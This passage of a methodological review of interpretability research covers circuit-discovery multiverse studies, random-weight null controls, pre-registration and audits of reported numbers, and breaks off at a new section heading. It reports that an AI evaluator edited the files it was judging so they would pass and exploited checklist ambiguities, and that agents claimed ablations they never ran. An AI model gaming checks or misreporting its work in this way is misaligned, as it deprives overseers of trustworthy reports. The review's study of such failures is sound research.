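The study used GPT-2 small and the IOI task. Its specifications combined seven search methods, seven types of ablation, up to four kinds of corrupted prompt, four metrics, three thresholds, two prompt variants and five seeds. Mahale took every setting from a published implementation and planned 18,480 specifications. One search method crashed every time, leaving 15,840. In 8,279 of these, no circuit met the threshold, so 7,561 produced a result. Losses ranged from 0.3% of specifications for one metric to 78% for another, so a single metric supplied 52% of the results instead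 of the planned 25%.

A fixed program turned each circuit into a statement about where it was mainly located (early, middle or late layers) and how large it was (sparse, moderate or distributed). This allows nine different statements. The flip rate is the probability that two specifications chosen at random give different ones:

F = 1 − Σ n(c)(n(c) − 1) / (N(N − 1))

Here n(c) is the number of specifications that gave statement c, and N is 7,561. The flip rate was 73.2%, and the highest possible rate with nine statements is about 89%. The most common statement, which 41% of specifications gave, described a large circuit in the early layers. The next most common, which 28% gave, described a small circuit in the late layers.

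| What Mahale held fixed or left out | Flip rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 73.2% |
| Seed fixed | 73.1% |
| Prompt variant fixed | 72.3% |
| Type of ablation fixed | 70.1% |
| Metric fixed | 59.4% |
| Circuit size left out of the statement | 57.3% |
| Circuit size left out of the statement and held fixed | 27.1% |

The seed in this study only selects the prompts, and fixing it lowers the flip rate by just 0.0009. A pilot that ran one specification with five of these seeds could therefore get five matching results and still miss almost all the disagreement.

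Holding the metric fixed lowered the flip rate most, but only to 59.4%. The rows for single settings do not show what would happen if analysts agreed on several at once. Agreeing on both the type of ablation and the corrupted prompts might help more than agreeing on either alone, since their combination accounted for 79% of the variance in the logarithm of circuit size.

### The effect of circuit size

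The circuits overlapped very little, with a median Jaccard index of 4%. This is partly because they differ in size. A 10-edge circuit and a 10,000-edge circuit can't have an index above 0.1%, even if the larger contains all of the smaller, and such pairs make up 18% of all pairs in the study.

Circuit size also affects the comparison with chance. Mahale's random circuits of the same sizes had a flip rate of 67.7%, which made them seem more stable than the discovered ones. But a large random circuit touches every attention head and larger block in the model, so it always produces the same statement. When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size, the discovered circuits were more stable, with a flip rate of 27% compared with 42% for random ones. The search therefore finds something that random selection does not.

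This advantage held only up to 200 edges. Between 500 and 2,000 edges, discovered circuits were less stable than random ones, and at 5,000 and 10,000 edges, both kinds always gave a single statement. These very large circuits make up about 40% of the equal-size pairs and lower both average flip rates. Without them, the rates would be about 0.45 and 0.70.

The study is a single-author preprint on one model and one task, and Mahale has not yet run a planned replication on Pythia 160M. Mahale chose the rules for turning circuits into statements. Other boundaries between the size classes gave flip rates from 70% to 77%, so their exact placement matters little. But a different kind of statement, such as a list of heads and their functions, could be more or less stable.

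The 7,561 specifications may also not all be defensible. *A Multiverse of Good and Bad Controls* (2026) reanalysed three well-known multiverses from social science, keeping only specifications that fit a causal account someone would defend. One finding remained fragile, another's instability came from specifications without that justification, and the third, previously judged fragile, was now judged robust. In Mahale's study, each setting has a precedent, but that does not justify every combination. A third of the circuits had only ten edges, and the smallest circuits got about half the prompts right. Many analysts would have rejected the smallest circuits before writing any statement.

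### Whether different circuits mean different mechanisms

Two circuits can share no components and both be correct. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a position paper, gives an example. Components A and B each copy an input of 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either copy is 1. A circuit with only A reproduces the model perfectly, and so does one with only B. Forcing A to 1 when the input is 0 changes the output, which shows that A matters, and the same test works for B. Without those tests, the researcher should report that either pathway is enough, instead of presenting one as the mechanism.

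*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar finding in five Pythia models, which had to copy common or rare tokens from earlier in a sequence. The resulting 75 circuits differed in structure but worked across common and rare tokens. In every model above 70 million parameters, a core of edges shared by most conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

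The team also ran a positive control, a case where the difference is known to exist. They trained small models on a task with two rules that relied on different components, and their method detected the difference. This makes it less likely that they found no difference between common and rare tokens only because the method could not detect one.

Mahale argues that the circuits in *Explanation Multiplicity* are not interchangeable in this way. Mahale checked whether the circuits in each pair got the same prompts right. They agreed on 60% of prompts, almost exactly what chance would produce given their accuracy. Cohen's kappa was 0.015, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. But comparing circuits that barely perform the task provides little evidence about whether working circuits share a mechanism. The most accurate circuits agreed on about 92% of prompts, and the low kappa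 means that they failed on different prompts.

The two studies also varied different things. Bayat Makou and colleagues kept one search method and changed the tokens, while Mahale changed the method. To settle the question, researchers would need to take accurate circuits of similar size found by different methods and test whether parts of one can replace parts of another.

Some researchers test a circuit by keeping every outgoing edge of its components, including edges that the search did not select. Bayat Makou and colleagues also found that this raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points over keeping only the selected edges, so researchers need to report which edges they kept.

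### Running the method where there is nothing to find

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people and ran a standard analysis. It found brain regions that seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs, because the researchers had not corrected for the number of regions tested. The salmon was a null case, meaning that it was known to lack what the method is supposed to find.

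Interpretability researchers can make a null case by replacing a model's trained weights with random ones. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* turns this into a test. The researcher computes a score on the trained model, repeats the whole analysis on B randomised models, and calculates

p = (1 + number of randomised models that score at least as high) / (B + 1)

With B = 20, the lowest possible p-value is 1/21, or 0.048.

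The paper applies the test to probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a property from a model's activity. Probes on every layer of BERT predicted whether a film review was positive much better than chance, but none did significantly better than probes on 100 randomised copies of BERT. Words such as "awful" already reveal a review's tone, and some of that information survives random layers, so the result does not mean that BERT learned nothing about sentiment.

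A less drastic null case keeps the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent individual tokens before the first layer, and randomises the rest. In Pythia 160M, the embeddings of place names explained about 45% of the variation in location. The final trained layers predicted location better than randomised layers did, so the trained layers added to the information in the embeddings.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models with random weights. They scored each feature by how well a language model's description of it predicted its activity. In many settings, especially with larger models, the scores were similar for trained and randomised networks. When they replaced each token's embedding in a trained model with fresh random noise, the scores fell almost to chance.

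A high description score is therefore weak evidence that a feature reflects something the model learned. The range of tokens a feature responds to did distinguish trained networks from randomised ones. In trained models, this range was wider in later layers, while features in randomised models mostly still responded to only one or a few tokens. Heap and colleagues treat the range only as a rough sign of how abstract a feature is.

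Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model intact and restricted the SAE's training instead. Some SAEs had fixed random encoders or decoders, and others had decoder directions that could not move far from random starting points. The restricted SAEs scored 0.87 on interpretability and 0.73 on editing the model's behaviour, compared with 0.90 and 0.72 for fully trained SAEs.

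The loosest restriction lets each direction turn by up to 37 degrees, which leaves room for learning, and the interpretability comparison comes from a single run. Still, anyone who cites such a score as evidence for an SAE feature needs to know how well a restricted SAE does on the same test.

The usual control for a circuit is a random circuit. In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) compared published circuits with 100 random ones. The IOI and Greater-Than circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges. But both failed all three of the team's strict tests: they did not match the full model, disabling them left some relevant information in the model, and they contained unnecessary edges. The team could remove about 20% of the IOI circuit's edges with little effect on faithfulness.

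Even the result of a random control depends on the type of ablation. On IOI and Greater-Than, Shi and colleagues found that disabling the entire model did less damage than disabling the circuit alone when they ablated with activity from corrupted prompts. This odd result disappeared with zero ablation.

| Control | Explanation it helps to rule out |
|---|---|
| Random heads or edges, equal in number to the chosen ones | Ablating any components would have the same effect |
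| Model with all weights randomised | The method gives the same result on an untrained network |
| Randomised model with trained embeddings | The information was already in the individual tokens |
| SAE with fixed random parts | The score does not depend on what the SAE learned |
| Shuffled labels | The probe would do as well with meaningless labels |
| Positive control | The method found nothing because it cannot detect the effect |

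### What a pilot can afford

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* exempts exploratory work from its framework, so a pilot that only proposes a head for further study can reasonably skip most of these tests. If the pilot presents its result as evidence of a mechanism, it needs at least the controls that take little effort to run.

Researchers can often compute an alternative metric without running the model again. If they saved the model's output scores, they can calculate both the logit difference and the share of answers that flipped. They should report both results, even if only one supports the hypothesis.

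A random-component control takes slightly more compute. Ablating 20 random heads on 12 prompts takes 240 short runs. With only one random head, the p-value from the formula above could be no lower than 0.5. The random heads should come from the same layers as the target, because heads in other layers may have weaker effects for reasons unrelated to the hypothesis.

To count their analyses, researchers need only keep a log, which should include abandoned analyses and changes to the threshold. The report can then state that the effect appeared in, for example, 9 of 24 analyses. However, a log can't capture every choice. *ForkSCOPE* cites a 2022 study in which many teams analysed the same question, and the choices the organisers could identify explained only 2.6% of the variation in results.

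A dated plan, or pre-registration, separates decisions made before the results from those made after. It can be half a page that names the main metric, the type of ablation, the threshold, the control, the prompts to exclude and the result that would count against the hypothesis. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026) had such a plan for every paid experiment. The plans included the conclusions to draw from unwelcome results, and the paper reached two of them. *Natural Ungrokking* (2026) lists every registered prediction as passed, failed or impossible to score, including a failed prediction from its first pilot.

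The project behind *Pre-registered tests of solid-state-physics-inspired LLM compression* (2026) committed its plans as plain text files to a public repository before each pilot. It also had a program meant to enforce the plans, but found no evidence that the program ever ran. Commit dates don't prove when a plan was committed, because Git lets users set them. Uploading the plan to a public registry gives it a date that the researcher does not control. None of these measures reveals unpublished pilots.

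A pilot may include useful experiments that nobody planned. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) had registered plans for four of its five experiments. In a table of deviations, it states that the other had none and that readers should not treat its result as preregistered confirmatory evidence.

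## Audits of what interpretability reports disclose and claim

A dated plan or a log of abandoned analyses helps readers only if the report mentions it. Two 2026 audits examined what interpretability reports leave out and whether their claims match their evidence. One reran the experiments, and the other searched papers for the assumptions behind their causal claims.

### An audit that reran the experiments

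*The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) examined 30 research outputs, each a report with its code and data. Human researchers had published ten of them, and AI agents produced the other 20. Ten of the AI-produced outputs tried to replicate known results such as the IOI circuit, and the other ten explored open questions such as how a model represents sarcasm.

The team built an AI evaluator, MechEvalAgent, on the coding assistant Claude Code. It used a checklist of 23 pass-or-fail items under three headings. Coherence covers whether the plan, code, results and conclusions fit together. Reproducibility covers whether the code works and whether a fresh session of the same AI model, without access to the report, gets the same results. Generalizability covers whether the finding or method also works on a new model, new data or a similar task.

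MechEvalAgent assessed every output three times and counted a failure if it occurred in any run. One human expert per output also worked through the same checklist, including the reruns, in an average of 2.2 hours.

MechEvalAgent found at least one coherence failure in 80% of the outputs, at least one reproducibility failure in 93%, and at least one generalizability failure in 10%. The results for individual items are more informative than these overall rates.

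| What the output had to do | Outputs that failed, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Report uncertainty or significance for its key results, and explain what varies | 24 |
| Carry out every step of its plan | 7 |
| Justify its main choices and conclusions | 7 |
| Draw conclusions that match the recorded results | 1 |
| Run without errors in any block of code | 22 |
| Compute what the report describes | 20 |
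| Avoid duplicated code | 19 |
| Give numbers within 5% of the original when rerun | 11 |
| Lead to the same conclusions when rerun | 1 |

The 93% overstates the problem. Duplicated code is untidy, but it doesn't stop anyone from reproducing a result. The agents also made many of their coding errors early and fixed them in the next few blocks. When the evaluator reran the work, the numbers differed by more than 5% in 11 outputs, but the conclusions changed in only one.

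Twenty-four outputs had at least one coherence failure, and 24 failed the item on reporting uncertainty, so these must be the same 24 outputs. They include all 20 agent-written outputs and four of the ten human-written ones. The Wilson interval for the human failure rate runs from 17% to 69%, but it is only a rough guide because the ten were not a random sample of published projects.

The low failure rate for generalizability is weak evidence that the findings generalize, because each item needed only one working example to pass. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that the evaluator sometimes checked only a high-level claim on the new model, such as whether early layers had the same function. The human experts considered that insufficient.

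### Three mismatches between a report and its evidence

One agent studied how GPT-2 predicts three-letter acronyms and reported a correlation of 0.66 as a measure of how well its circuit matched the model. MechEvalAgent followed the written instructions, used the full dataset and got 0.72. The results differed because one line of the first agent's code restricted the calculation to the first 20 examples. The report did not mention this restriction, and the human expert missed it.

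The full dataset gave the better score, so the agent had not picked a flattering subset. But readers would still misjudge how precise the 0.66 was. If it is an ordinary correlation with one pair of values per example, 20 examples give a 95% interval of about 0.31 to 0.85. Adding "on the first 20 examples" would have let readers anticipate that much uncertainty.

A second agent tried to replicate the IOI circuit and described its results as evidence that "strongly supports" the hypothesis. In the same output, it reported that its circuit kept −4.2% of the full model's logit difference, meaning that with only that circuit running, the model on average slightly preferred the wrong name. The circuit published by Wang and colleagues kept 87% of the logit difference.

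Bai and colleagues suspect that the agent repeated the published conclusion from its training data despite its own result. The −4.2% is not evidence against the circuit of Wang and colleagues, because the agent had built a different one. The evidence supported a much more modest claim: "The circuit we selected did not reproduce the behaviour."

The third mismatch was in a study of how a model handles instructions in several languages. The report gave one neuron's support value as +0.13, as if this were the average over the whole task. A human expert found that the value came from the translation subtask alone, which MechEvalAgent missed. If the task had four equally weighted subtasks, for example, and the neuron had no effect on the other three, the average would be only about +0.03.

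Other outputs had similar problems. In a study of unanswerable questions, ablating the supposedly important circuit had only 0.73 times the effect of ablating random components. In *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, a talk about the same project, Tan described agents that claimed to have run ablations missing from their code. One agent's "validation" only checked whether a component was on a list of allowed components.

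The human-written projects had gaps as well. One paper on removing concepts from language models reported a probing analysis and tests against attacks, but its public code included neither. The researchers may have run both and left the scripts out of the release, but outsiders cannot check the results.

### How far to trust the evaluator

Bai and colleagues report that MechEvalAgent found 67 of the 87 failures that the human experts identified and raised 51 more. Multiplying the averages per project in their charts by 30 gives different totals, with 69 of 86 failures found and 68 more raised by MechEvalAgent alone. They do not explain the discrepancy. MechEvalAgent found 77% of the failures the experts identified by the first count and 80% by the second.

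This is better evidence than the headline agreement rate of over 80%. The experts recorded about 86 failures in roughly 600 checks, so an evaluator that passed every item would have agreed with them about 86% of the time. A measure that corrects for chance agreement, such as Cohen's kappa, would have been more useful.

It is less clear whether the additional failures are real problems. The experts rated MechEvalAgent's assessments above 4.7 out of 5 on average, but they saw its explanations when rating, and all three co-wrote the paper. Some of the additional failures also concern duplicated code, where the experts and the evaluator agreed on only 30% to 40% of outputs.

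Only one expert reviewed each output, so the audit cannot show how often two experts would agree. *An Audit of Machine Learning Experiments on Software Defect Prediction* (2026) used a stronger design. All authors first reviewed one paper together and refined their definitions. Then two of them read each remaining paper independently and resolved their disagreements.

Human experts can also be wrong. In a study of uncertainty, they criticized an agent for switching to GPT-2 Medium without justification. The code showed that the agent switched only after the first model failed to load. The report should have included this reason, but the choice was not arbitrary.

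In early runs, MechEvalAgent sometimes edited the files it was evaluating so that they would pass, so the team restricted its access. It also tended to use ambiguities in the checklist to avoid giving a failing result. Tan said in the talk that the team did not know how to evaluate the evaluator.

The finding on missing uncertainty is the best supported. Agreement with the experts was 90% to 100% on most of the consistency items, and the failure rate stayed at 80% when the team counted only failures found in at least two of the three runs. Readers can also check this item without running code.

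Other items depend heavily on access to the code. When the team gave the evaluator only the written report, its agreement with the experts on reproducibility fell from 81% to 26%, mainly because the evaluator recorded too many failures. An auditor who sees only part of a project can easily conclude that something is missing when it is in another part.

### Unstated assumptions behind causal claims

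In *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, Lin and Liu (2026) looked for another kind of omission, undisclosed identification assumptions. These are conditions that must hold before an experimental result supports a particular causal claim. In the invented 12-prompt pilot, ablating the target head flipped nine answers. To conclude that the head carries the name, the researcher has to assume that the ablation did not flip answers in some other way, such as by feeding later layers activity unlike any they normally receive.

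Lin and Liu list three such assumptions for activation patching: that the chosen components account for every causal pathway, that patching does not activate a dormant parallel pathway, and that the metric captures the behaviour of interest. Finding a large patching effect doesn't test any of these. Lin and Liu object to what they call validation-metric substitution, where researchers use a score such as faithfulness to support a causal claim without stating the assumptions that connect the two.

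The audit's first sample was ten well-known papers on circuits, SAEs, causal abstraction (matching a network to a simpler causal model) and probing, which one person read and coded. None had a section devoted to identification assumptions, although six discussed some assumptions elsewhere. None had a full test that could have shown an assumption to be false, although three had a partial one. Five substituted a validation metric for a statement of assumptions, three did so in part, and two kept the metric and the assumptions separate.

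Two people then independently coded 30 papers, using only the title, abstract, research area, venue and year.

| Question | Papers given the same code by both | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| What kind of causal claim does the abstract make? | 80% | 0.56 |
| Does the paper disclose its assumptions? | 57% | 0.26 |
| Does it test or stress them? | 77% | 0.52 |
| Does a validation metric take their place? | 77% | 0.43 |

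Substitution appears in 19 of the 30 papers if disagreements are resolved with the more lenient code, and in 26 if they are resolved with the stricter one. Another coder later went through the 30 records, and their agreement with the earlier settled codes on disclosure was close to chance (kappa = 0.08).

Lin and Liu argue that the low agreement on disclosure supports their case, because papers with clear statements of assumptions would be easy to code. Agreement may also have been low because the rubric did not define "partial" disclosure well enough; the coders disagreed over whether ordinary remarks about limitations should count. Abstracts also rarely have room for assumptions, so the coders may have had too little information to judge.

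Lin and Liu describe the absence of a dedicated section in all 30 papers as their robust finding, but the evidence for it comes from the ten papers coded from their main text. For the 30 papers, neither coder saw a sign of such a section in the abstract, but an abstract cannot show which sections a paper contains.

Ten papers are too few to say how common the omission is. Even in a random sample, finding no such section in ten papers would be compatible with up to 26% of papers having one. Lin and Liu chose their papers deliberately, and they say the results are not estimates of prevalence. Their argument that causal claims need stated assumptions does not depend on the count. Still, a dedicated section is a demanding standard for a field that has no such convention, and six of the papers partly discuss their assumptions without one.

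Lin and Liu describe some of the audited work inaccurately. They write that Wang and colleagues patched ten attention heads, but the IOI circuit has 26. They also write that Wang and colleagues never engaged with the possibility of parallel pathways, although Wang and colleagues identified backup heads. Finally, they write that the features in *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken and colleagues, 2023) came from GPT-2, but that work studied a small one-layer model.

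These slips do not change the count of dedicated sections, and Lin and Liu had already credited Wang and colleagues with a partial discussion of assumptions. But the slips are a reason to check the code assigned to any individual paper before citing it, which readers can do because Lin and Liu released the evidence and justification for each code.

### How often papers report error bars and seeds

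Missing error bars are an old problem in machine learning. *NIPS* (2018), a review of 121 papers, found confidence intervals in about 30% of them and a formal statistical comparison of models in 3%. It cites an earlier review of the International Conference on Machine Learning from 1999 to 2003, which found confidence intervals or something similar in 19% to 48% of each year's papers.

More recent reviews cover particular parts of the field. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) examined 445 articles that introduced tests for language models and found that statistical testing was rare. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation problems, cites that review's figure for how rare it was. *Assessing Reproducibility in Evolutionary Computation* (2026) covers research on algorithms that search for solutions by imitating natural selection.

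| Review | What it counted | Share of papers |
|---|---|---|
| *NIPS* | Confidence intervals | about 30% |
| *Measuring what Matters* | Uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16% |
| *Assessing Reproducibility in Evolutionary Computation* | Statistical tests | 49% |
| *Assessing Reproducibility in Evolutionary Computation* | Corrections for multiple tests | 14% |

The percentages measure different things, so they do not rank the fields. They also do not show whether readers could tell what each error bar covers, which the checklist of Bai and colleagues required. The number of runs can be missing too. In *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning*, Ritzert (2026) used language models to extract results from 885 papers on learning from networks of connected data, and assumed four runs whenever the number was unavailable.

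NeurIPS introduced a reproducibility checklist for submissions in 2019. According to *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (2020), researchers answered that they had clearly defined their metrics and statistics for 87% of papers, but marked error bars as not applicable for 36%. That can be reasonable for a mathematical proof. Researchers running an interpretability pilot might give the same answer because the model's forward passes are deterministic, but they would overlook the uncertainty about other prompts and training seeds.

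Seeds are harder to audit, because papers that used only one may never mention it. *We need to talk about random seeds* (2022) reviews the 85 relevant articles found by searching an archive of language-processing research for the phrases "random seed" and "neural network". Of these, 24 used a single fixed seed, and another 24 compared models by changing only the seed. The other 37 used seeds to choose the best model, combine several models or measure sensitivity to the seed.

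The search missed articles that never mentioned a seed, which the author thinks probably used just one. The share of all such articles that used a single seed is therefore likely to be higher than the 28% in this sample. One reader classified the articles, and the author calls the analysis illustrative.

The article objects to a single fixed seed partly because another seed might perform better, and it recommends optimizing the seed like any other setting. This makes sense when the goal is the best possible model. An interpretability pilot that tries five seeds should instead report all five, because keeping only the seed with the clearest circuit would inflate the effect in the same way as reporting only the best of 144 heads.

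None of these reviews covers interpretability specifically. The most direct evidence for that field comes from the small sample of Bai and colleagues, in which six of the ten human-written projects adequately reported the uncertainty in their key results. Bai and colleagues did not count how many projects trained more than one model or SAE.

### Omissions and false claims

An audit can show that a report omits information, provided the auditor read every part where it could have appeared. It can also find a conclusion that contradicts a result in the same report, as with the −4.2% circuit. Neither finding shows whether the claim about the model is true. A head may have a large, stable effect even though the researcher printed no error bar, and a circuit may be correct even though the paper never states its assumptions.

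Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, argue that interpretability papers often describe correlations in causal language. They add that if ablating a circuit changes a model's behaviour, the result holds for that ablation and those prompts, even if the paper goes too far in calling the circuit "the mechanism".

Rerunning the code can show that a number is wrong or applies to fewer cases than the report implies. Showing that the claim itself is false usually requires a new experiment, such as the same ablation on new templates or in another trained model.

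Passing an audit is also limited evidence. A pilot study could satisfy the checklist of Bai and colleagues and still assign an attention head a role that it does not have in a retrained model.

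## Checking reported numbers against tables and runs

A researcher can make a mistake when taking a number from a run, calculating with it or copying it into the text. Finding these mistakes takes three checks.

| Check | What it needs | Example of a mistake it can find |
|---|---|---|
| Text against table | The report | The text gives 40 prompts per template and the table gives 50 |
| Table against its own arithmetic | The report | The rows do not add up to the total |
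| Table against the run that produced it | The saved results, code and logs | The target head's row contains the control head's result |

A number can pass the first two checks and fail the third. For example, an AI agent computed a correlation of 0.66 on only 20 examples. The figure was correct for those examples, but readers could learn only from the code that the agent had used no others.

### Impossible averages

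Suppose the report on the invented 12-prompt pilot gave the target head's flip rate as 0.78. A reader could tell that this is wrong without seeing any data, because 9 flips out of 12 is 0.75 and 10 out of 12 is 0.83.

Brown and Heathers (2017) turned this idea into a general test in *The GRIM Test* (granularity-related inconsistency of means). They designed it for psychology, where many measurements are whole numbers, such as ratings from 1 to 7. The mean of n whole numbers is always a whole number divided by n. To test a reported mean, a reader multiplies it by n, rounds to the nearest whole number, divides by n again and rounds to the reported precision. The test also applies to a flip rate, which is a mean of zeros and ones. In the pilot, 0.78 × 12 = 9.36, which rounds to 9, and 9/12 = 0.75, so the reported 0.78 fails the test.

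GRIM works best in small samples. With 12 prompts, only 13 of the 101 two-decimal values from 0.00 to 1.00 are possible, so the test would catch a random slip almost nine times in ten. With 50 prompts, about half the values are possible, and with 100 or more, all of them are. An extra decimal place makes the test useful in larger samples. For example, Moghadasi and Ghaderi reported an accuracy of 79.7% on 300 prompts. Their two failure counts, 42 and 19, leave 239 correct answers, or 79.67%, which matches the reported accuracy.

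An impossible value does not show what went wrong. The researcher may have mistyped 0.75, or they may have dropped three prompts and forgotten to change the sample size, since 7 out of 9 is 0.78. GRIM can't test the pilot's mean drop in logit difference, because the individual drops are not whole numbers.

Brown and Heathers started with 260 recent psychology articles and could test 71 of them. Of those, 36 appeared to contain at least one impossible mean, and 16 contained several. The 71 are not representative of psychology, since the test works only on whole-number data from fairly small samples.

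### Recomputing p-values

Readers can also check many p-values by recomputing them from the test statistic and its degrees of freedom. Nuijten, Hartgerink and colleagues (2015) automated this check in *The prevalence of statistical reporting errors in psychology (1985–2013)* with a program called statcheck. It converts an article to plain text, finds results in American Psychological Association format, recomputes each p-value and compares it with the reported one. A mismatch counts as an inconsistency, or as a gross inconsistency if the two values fall on different sides of 0.05.

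In the pilot, the mean drop of 1.2 and the standard deviation of 1.5 give t = 1.2/(1.5/√12) = 2.77. With 11 degrees of freedom, p is 0.018 if we ignore the templates. If the researcher mistyped the result as "t(11) = 1.77, p = 0.018", statcheck would recompute p as 0.10 and report a gross inconsistency. Only the test statistic would be wrong, but nobody could tell that without the data.

The program statcheck allows for rounding. For example, it accepts a result of t(28) = 2.0 with p < .05, even though the p-value recomputed from t = 2.0 is 0.055. The unrounded t could be as high as 2.05, which would put p just below 0.05.

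Nuijten and colleagues ran statcheck on articles from eight psychology journals.

| Unit | Number checked | With an inconsistency | With a gross inconsistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| p-values | 258,105 | 9.7% | 1.4% |
| Articles | 16,695 | 49.6% | 12.9% |

The rates for articles are higher because an article counts if even one of its p-values is wrong, and the median article had 11.

Statcheck was validated against an earlier manual check of 49 articles. It extracted 67.5% of the results found manually, missing those in tables or in formats it could not read. Its rate of inconsistencies was also higher, at 7.2% compared with 4.3%. Most of the difference came from counting "p = .000" as an error, and the rest from corrections for multiple tests, which statcheck does not recognise. The rates of gross inconsistencies were much closer, at 1.0% and 0.9%, so the table's 1.4% for gross inconsistencies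 is probably more reliable than its 9.7% for all inconsistencies.

Gross inconsistencies were more common among p-values reported as significant (1.56%) than among those reported as nonsignificant (0.97%). Nuijten and colleagues suggest several explanations, including deliberate rounding and journals' preference for significant results. Researchers may also be less likely to double-check results they expected, so numbers that support a pilot's hypothesis need at least as much checking as those that don't.

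Statcheck cannot recompute many interpretability results, such as Jaccard indices. Researchers can still make similar checks possible by printing the numbers behind each statistic. For example, a reader can use the pilot's 7 and 0 discordant prompts to confirm p = 0.016 on a calculator. Researchers who correct a p-value for a search through many heads should say so and also give the uncorrected value.

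### Recomputing a published table

Readers can recompute several results in Mahale's multiverse study from its published tables. One table lists how many specifications Mahale kept and discarded for each metric. The sums below are recalculated from those counts.

| Metric | Kept | Discarded | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 3,947 | 13 | 3,960 |
| KL divergence | 1,467 | 2,493 | 3,960 |
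| Logit difference | 1,270 | 2,690 | 3,960 |
| Sufficiency | 877 | 3,083 | 3,960 |
| Total | 7,561 | 8,279 | 15,840 |

The kept specifications add up to 7,561, as the text reports. Each metric has the same total, as expected when every metric is combined with the same searches. The flip rate is also correct, since Mahale lists how many specifications gave each of the nine statements, and putting those counts into the formula gives 1 − 15,341,442/57,161,160 = 0.7316.

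The descriptions of the numbers are less consistent. In the abstract, Mahale refers to "15,840 pre-registered specifications". In the methods section, the pre-registered plan has 18,480, and 15,840 is the number left after one search method crashed. The abstract is defensible if it means that all 15,840 were in the plan, but many readers would take 15,840 to be the size of the plan.

Mahale writes in a table caption that the instability "lives entirely below 2,000 edges", but the flip rate in that table is 57% for circuits with exactly 2,000 edges, one of the highest in the table. The rate is zero at the next size, 5,000 edges, so "at or below 2,000 edges" would have been correct.

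Neither slip changes the study's results, and unusually careful checks missed both. Mahale generated every table directly from the stored results. One script recomputed the main results, and another confirmed that every number in the manuscript matched a value derived from the stored results. Both 15,840 and 2,000 are real values from the study, so a script that compares only values would accept them even if the surrounding words were wrong.

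### How common mistakes are in published AI papers

In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) used the language model GPT-5 to look for mistakes in 2,500 papers from two machine learning conferences and one journal. One pass through each paper listed possible mistakes, and a second tried to remove false alarms. They counted only objective mistakes, such as wrong calculations, faulty proofs, references to the wrong equation and contradictions between text and tables. They excluded grammar and matters of judgement, such as novelty or the choice of experiment.

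The system flagged an average of 4.66 mistakes per paper. More than half were in mathematics, and 9.3%, or about four for every ten papers, were in tables or figures. The table and figure category includes wrong calculations, wrong captions and disagreements with the text.

The researchers reviewed 316 flagged mistakes in 60 papers and confirmed 263 as real, a precision of 83.2%. They reviewed the mistakes themselves and chose only papers with at least one potentially serious flagged mistake, so the precision could be different in the full sample. Some false alarms came from errors in converting the PDF to text. In one case, the conversion dropped a square root sign, so the system flagged a correct formula as wrong.

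The system also missed mistakes. When the researchers planted 90 in copies of their own papers, it found 60% of them, and 62% of those in tables and figures. If the 83.2% precision and 60% detection rate both held for the full sample, the true average would be about 4.66 × 0.832/0.60 = 6.5 mistakes per paper. But planted mistakes may be easier or harder to find than natural ones.

Most confirmed mistakes were minor. One robotics paper gave 500 optimization steps in the text and 1,000 in a table. Readers can see that one of the numbers is wrong, but they need the code or the log to find out which.

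Bianchi and colleagues made a similar slip in their abstract, where they write that the system can propose correct fixes for 75.8% of the identified mistakes. In the body of the paper, they report that the system proposed fixes for 207 of the 240 confirmed mistakes they examined, and that 157 of those fixes were correct. The 75.8% is therefore the share of proposed fixes that were correct (157/207), while the share of mistakes with a correct fix is 65.4% (157/240).

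### Real numbers from the wrong source

*Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) studied how often a correctly calculated number describes the wrong thing. It examined papers that AI agents wrote for a benchmark in the physical and computational sciences. None of the papers was about interpretability, but the benchmark released each agent's files, so the researchers could compare the reported numbers with the saved results.

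The researchers labelled 256 numbers from 18 submissions. Of these, 45 were settings or extraction errors. The other 211 were results, and 158 of them were traceable, meaning that a saved result gave the same value for the quantity in the paper. The remaining 53 were unsupported. For 47 of them, the value was in the files but belonged to something else, and for six the researchers found no source.

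After adjusting for how the sample was chosen, an estimated 81% of unsupported numbers were real values from the wrong source. The same kinds of mistake could easily happen in the 12-prompt pilot.

| Mistake | Example from the agents' papers | Equivalent in the 12-prompt pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong statistic | A standard deviation from another run, reported as an error rate | Giving the standard deviation of 1.5 as the mean drop |
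| Wrong condition | The baseline's score of 0.9992, reported for the new method | Giving the control head's 2 flips as the target head's |
| Wrong level of averaging | One seed's error, reported as the mean over three seeds | Giving template A's drop of 2.3 as the mean over all templates |
| Unrelated number | A running time of 1.57 seconds, reported as a multiplier | Giving a threshold from the settings file as an effect |

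Some of the six numbers without a source came from earlier literature, and the agents may have calculated others while writing without saving them, so the numbers were not necessarily invented.

Two members of the research team labelled the numbers. They agreed on 94% of the 48 numbers that both labelled (kappa = 0.89), but only after one of them revised four labels to fit the written rules. Before that, kappa was 0.75. When the same person relabelled 20 earlier numbers, every change was towards "wrong source", so the original labels may understate the problem.

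The simplest automated check searches an agent's files for the reported value. It is almost useless for catching unsupported numbers, accepting between 87% and 95% of them, depending on the sample. The files contain so many numbers that a short decimal will usually match one by chance. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues changed the last digits of reported values, 88% of the altered values still matched a number in the files.

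### Matching the words as well as the value

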